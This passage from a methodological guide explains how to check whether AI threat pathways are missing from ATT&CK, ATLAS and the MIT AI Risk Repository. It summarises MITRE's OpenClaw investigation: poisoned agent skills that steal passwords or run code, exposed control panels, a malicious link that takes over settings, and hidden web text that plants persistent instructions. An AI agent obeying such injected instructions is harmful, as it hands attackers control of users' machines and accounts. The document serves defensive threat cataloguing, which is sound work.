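2. Search the full text of the baseline, including broader entries.
3. Check other catalogues and recent literature.
4. Group whatever is left by theme.

As with SQL injection in ATT&CK, searching the names of entries isn't enough. In one pathway, a criminal publishes an add-on, called a skill, for the AI agent OpenClaw, and hidden instructions in the skill steal the user's passwords. The ATLAS entry for publishing such an add-on is *Publish Poisoned AI Agent Tool*, so an analyst who searched the entry names for "skill" or "OpenClaw" would miss it. A full-text search for "OpenClaw" would find it, because the definition names OpenClaw Hub as one place where attackers publish these tools. A full-text search for "skill" would not, so the analyst should also search for what the attacker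 does.

A shared word isn't enough for a match, though. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George et al., 2025) found that documents use "red teaming" for different activities carried out by different people. An analyst trying to reduce the number of uncovered pathways may be tempted to accept such matches, so the codebook's test for a full match should still apply.

In the third step, the analyst searches incident databases, conference papers, security researchers' reports and catalogues outside the baseline. A pathway found there is still missing from the baseline, but the discovery method wasn't the first to describe it. The analyst should record the search terms and the date so someone else can repeat the search.

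For the 40 pathways, the results might be:

| Result | Pathways |
|---|---|
| Still too vague after rewriting | 2 |
| Described in the baseline under other words | 7 |
| Described in the baseline at a more general level | 4 |
| Outside the baseline's scope, but in another catalogue | 6 |
| Missing from every catalogue, but in recent literature | 8 |
| Not found anywhere | 13 |

The evaluator should move the 11 pathways that the baseline does describe back to "covered". That leaves 27 clear pathways missing from the baseline, of which 13 are candidates for novelty. Both numbers are worth publishing. The other 14, which the analyst found elsewhere, could help someone choose a better baseline, and 8 of them might interest a catalogue's editors.

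To group the last 13 pathways, the analyst writes down what each one contains that the catalogues lack. The analyst should also include the missing parts of partly covered pathways. For example, the seemingly unrelated invoice fraud and bridge inspections would both be partly covered. In both, a check is no longer independent of what it is supposed to check, because of the agents' shared memory in the fraud and retraining on flawed reports in the inspections. That could be a useful new category, and an analyst who read only the fully uncovered pathways would miss it.

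Some pathways won't belong to any theme. It is better to list them separately than to invent a broad category for them.

### How the MIT team revised its categories

Researchers also improve taxonomies by grouping the leftovers. The MIT team used best-fit framework synthesis, which starts with an existing set of categories and changes it to accommodate the items that don't fit. Slattery and colleagues explain that this is faster than building categories from scratch, but that the starting framework affects how people interpret everything they code.

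The MIT AI Risk Repository team needed two starting frameworks because some of their sources classified the causes of risks and others classified the harms. For harms, they chose a 2022 taxonomy by Weidinger and colleagues, which had six areas and 20 subcategories. It was widely cited and unusually comprehensive, although it dealt only with language models. The team used its descriptions as rules for coding a sample of risks, looked for themes among the risks that didn't fit, changed the categories and coded more.

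| Stage | Risks coded | Main changes | Subcategories afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting taxonomy | None | None | 20 |
| First round | 100 | Added a seventh area, for the capability and safety of AI systems, and subcategories such as governance failure | 24 |
| Second round | Another 100 | Reworded categories to apply beyond language models and merged some of them | 22 |
| Third round | The remaining 577 | Separated dangerous capabilities from AI pursuing its own goals | 23 |
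| 2025 update | Risks from newly added documents | Added multi-agent risks | 24 |

The seventh area became the domain "AI system safety, failures and limitations", which is now the repository's largest. Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy had no place for general technical failures, and these were among the most common risks left over in the first round. The risks left over from a sample of 100 can therefore reveal a very large gap in a taxonomy.

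Not every category created from the leftovers lasted. Lethal autonomous weapons had their own subcategory after the first round but not by the end of the second, and the final taxonomy mentions them under cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. A mapping team should therefore treat its first themes as provisional, especially those based on two or three pathways.

For causes, the team started with Yampolskiy's 2016 taxonomy of eight routes to dangerous AI. It combines two times (before and after deployment) with four causes: somebody's intention, somebody's mistake, the environment and the AI system itself. Here the coders struggled mainly with the questions, because "cause" was too broad and seemed to include intent and timing as well. They replaced it with "actor", and later with "entity" after an expert objected that "actor" blurred the line between AI agents and AI tools. They also cut the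 options to three per factor, because most clearly described risks fitted one of two main options and "other" could hold the rest.

Several coders on a mapping team may also be unable to place a pathway because they understand "actor" differently. If so, the team should clarify the question before it adds a category.

The MIT AI Risk Repository team considered its domain taxonomy complete for the first 777 risks. Then its expert consultation brought in a 2025 report on what can go wrong when AI systems interact, such as collusion or failures that spread from one system to another. No existing category fit these risks, so the team added a subdomain. Burges Salmon's *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a law firm's summary of the update, lists this among the main changes. Only 5% of the repository's documents, or about three, discuss multi-agent risks. The earlier taxonomy reflected its sources,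 which contained little about these risks.

After adding a category, a team should also recheck the pathways it has already filed elsewhere. It may have put some in a similar category only because the right one didn't exist yet.

### A taxonomy that fits 98% of its own material

Saeri and colleagues at MIT and partner institutions used a similar method to classify mitigations, which are actions that make a risk less likely or less harmful. They collected 831 mitigations from 13 documents, including government guidance, proposed legislation and research reports.

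They grouped the mitigations from four documents by theme rather than starting from a single published framework, and tried five ways of organising them, such as by who carries out the action or which risk it addresses. Combining two ways worked best, so that mitigations were classified by the stage in an AI system's life and by whether the action targets the technology or people's behaviour. They then changed the taxonomy to accommodate the mitigations that didn't fit, tested it on a new document, and repeated this process three times.

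The resulting taxonomy has four categories and 23 subcategories, which cover 815 of the 831 mitigations (98%). Saeri and colleagues left the other 16 unclassified. This was sensible, because adding a few broad subcategories could have raised coverage to 100% without making the taxonomy more useful.

The 98% doesn't show how well the taxonomy would work on other material, because the count includes mitigations that the team had used to build it. Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) give some idea of this in a later paper, *When AI Fails, What Works?* They collected 9,705 news articles about AI incidents, used GPT-5-mini to extract what people had done in response, and found such actions in 6,893 of them.

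The model then drafted categories from batches of these actions. The researchers compared the drafts with the MIT mitigation taxonomy by hand and grouped the subcategories that didn't match. They added two subcategories to existing categories, plus four new categories containing another seven:

- *Corrective and restrictive actions*, such as withdrawing a feature or pausing a product's launch.
- *Legal, regulatory and enforcement actions*, such as lawsuits and government investigations.
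- *Financial, economic and market controls*, such as compensation or a ban on selling to public bodies.
- *Avoidance and denial*, in which an organisation rejects responsibility or denies that any harm occurred.

Finally, GPT-5-mini labelled the actions in each article with up to five of the 32 subcategories. Of the 23,994 labels, 14,365 went to the original 23 subcategories and 9,629 to the nine new ones. Popchanovska and colleagues describe this as a 67% expansion (9,629 divided by 14,365). A mapping team would be more interested that 60% of all labels fitted the original taxonomy.

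The drop from 98% to 60% probably exaggerates the original taxonomy's weakness. The model could choose from both old and new subcategories, some of which are similar. It might have put an action under the old "Access Management" without the new "Usage and Access Limitations". Denying responsibility also isn't a mitigation under the definition Saeri and colleagues used. Popchanovska and colleagues themselves say that it limits an organisation's liability instead of directly reducing harm, so these labels are better described as out of scope than as a gap.

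The two projects also used very different sources. The 13 documents mostly set out what organisations should do about risk, while news reports also record what courts and regulators did after something went wrong. Lawsuits and product withdrawals are common responses to AI incidents, but a taxonomy that looked almost complete had no specific place for them. This is a good reason to test a taxonomy on other kinds of sources.

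The extended taxonomy has the same problem, because the researchers built it from the same articles they then labelled. Its coverage of real responses will remain unknown until someone tests it on incidents that were not used in the revision.

### Measuring coverage on pathways kept out of the revision

If a team keeps changing its categories until every pathway fits, coverage will be 100% however good or bad the categories are. The figure is informative only if the team sets some pathways aside before it starts and measures coverage on those.

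Suppose a team has 200 pathways and sets aside 60 at random, unread. The existing categories cover 112 of the other 140. The team studies the remaining 28, adds four categories and revises several definitions until all 140 fit. It then freezes the taxonomy and gives the 60 unread pathways to coders who took no part in the revision.

| | Existing taxonomy | Revised taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| 140 pathways used in the revision | 112 (80%) | 140 (100%) |
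| 60 pathways set aside | 48 (80%) | 53 (88%) |

The revision appears to gain 20 percentage points on the first set but only about 8 on the second. The 88% is the better estimate for further pathways found by the same method, with a 95% interval from about 78% to 94%. Some of the new categories evidently describe a few particular pathways rather than a wider type of threat.

The team should put near-duplicate pathways on the same side of the split. Language models often produce the same idea several times in different settings, and a pathway about a hospital's booking agent isn't much of a test if the team has already made a category for the same failure at a hotel.

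The team also learns little from a random split about pathways from other sources. If a language model wrote all 200 pathways, the 60 set aside will have the same patterns and omissions as the rest. The team can make the test harder by setting aside a whole source, such as one expert workshop or a year of incident reports. Testing on a new document, as Saeri and colleagues did between revisions, works the same way if the team records how much of the document fits before changing anything.

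Each test set works only once. When the team reads the seven pathways that didn't fit and adds a category for them, all 60 pathways in the set become part of the revision, so the next version needs to be tested on new ones.

Even a proper test of this kind can't detect a catch-all category, so the coders still need to rate how well each pathway fits its category. A pathway that fits the revised taxonomy may still be new, since the team has only given it a category.

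### How a gap enters an attack catalogue

A team that finds a pathway is really missing from a catalogue may want the editors to add it. ATLAS is a recent example of how quickly that can happen.

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that can act across a user's computer and accounts without continuous supervision. In early 2026, security researchers reported problems with it, and MITRE (2026) investigated four of them.

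| Date | What researchers found or demonstrated |
|---|---|
| 25 January | Hundreds of OpenClaw control panels were open to the internet. A researcher could read stored login details and, by typing requests to the agent, gain full control of the container it ran in. |
| 26 January | A poisoned skill on a public registry could run an attacker's code on the user's computer. |
| 1 February | Clicking one malicious link could change the agent's settings and let an attacker take over the computer. |
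| 3 February | Hidden text on a web page could make the agent run a script that added lasting instructions to its future prompts, so that an attacker could keep sending it commands. |

MITRE published its report on 9 February, six days after the last of these. The team mapped each incident to ATLAS tactics and techniques, combined the results in a graph and looked for techniques that appeared repeatedly. Prompt injection, the misuse of an agent's tools and changes to its configuration were among the most common. Defenders have good reason to start with the techniques that attackers rely on, which Sundar (2026) calls "chokepoints" in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*.

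MITRE counted seven new techniques in the investigation, but the report doesn't mark which ones are new. Its table names 14 techniques and sub-techniques, at least two of which, AI Agent Context Poisoning and the theft of data through an agent's tools, had been in ATLAS since September 2025. Counting every name in the table as new would give twice MITRE's number.

MITRE also describes the seven as unique to OpenClaw, but adds that all the techniques had been demonstrated or used elsewhere. Both statements can't be true in the ordinary sense of "unique", so the most sensible reading is that the seven were new to ATLAS. Some techniques in the table, such as Drive-by Compromise and Escape to Host, have also long been in ATT&CK.

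Cunningham and Dotter describe the first ATLAS Rapid Response Report as the start of a faster way to analyse AI security incidents. The project behind it also made it easier for outsiders to propose techniques and case studies. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024), which covers an earlier phase, lists four techniques that researchers added after studying incidents. In one incident, attackers exploited a vulnerability for seven months to steal information and computing power. Two of the four techniques concern nonexistent names that language models produce. Attackers discover these names, then publish something harmful under them.

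All four OpenClaw cases came from researchers who had found a real weakness or shown that an attack worked. A written scenario isn't enough for ATLAS, so a team with a list of proposed pathways would do best to ask a security group to test them and then submit the results as case studies. Even a successful test wouldn't be enough for ATT&CK.

The MIT team accepts suggestions for documents and missing risks through a public form, and screens proposed documents about every three months. A pathway to gradual social harm, which nobody could demonstrate in a laboratory, has a better chance of entering the repository if it is published as part of a broader classification of AI risks.

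### What an uncovered code supports

For each remaining pathway, the evaluator can make a narrow claim, such as "We found no match in ATT&CK Enterprise v20.1, ATLAS data v5.0.0 or MIT AI Risk Repository version 4 on 1 December 2026." If the analyst also searched the literature, the evaluator can add the sources and search terms. The date matters because the next release may contain the pathway.

The claim that a pathway is uncovered doesn't establish whether it could happen. Suppose a language model proposes that an AI system will train pigeons to carry stolen data out of a secure building. The pathway has a clear actor, method and harm. It probably isn't in any catalogue, but only because nobody has thought it worth recording, so it would pass every step of the sorting procedure.

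A pathway isn't important just because it is missing from all three sources. Prompt injection is in both ATLAS and ATT&CK, and it was among the most common techniques in the OpenClaw investigation, so a company that uses AI agents should probably worry about it more than about most of the 13 pathways the analyst couldn't find in any of them. Specialists still have to judge whether each step of those 13 pathways could work, how likely each full sequence is and how much harm it would cause. They should rate the 13 mixed in with some covered pathways, without knowing which are new, because novelty can make a weak idea look more interesting than it is.
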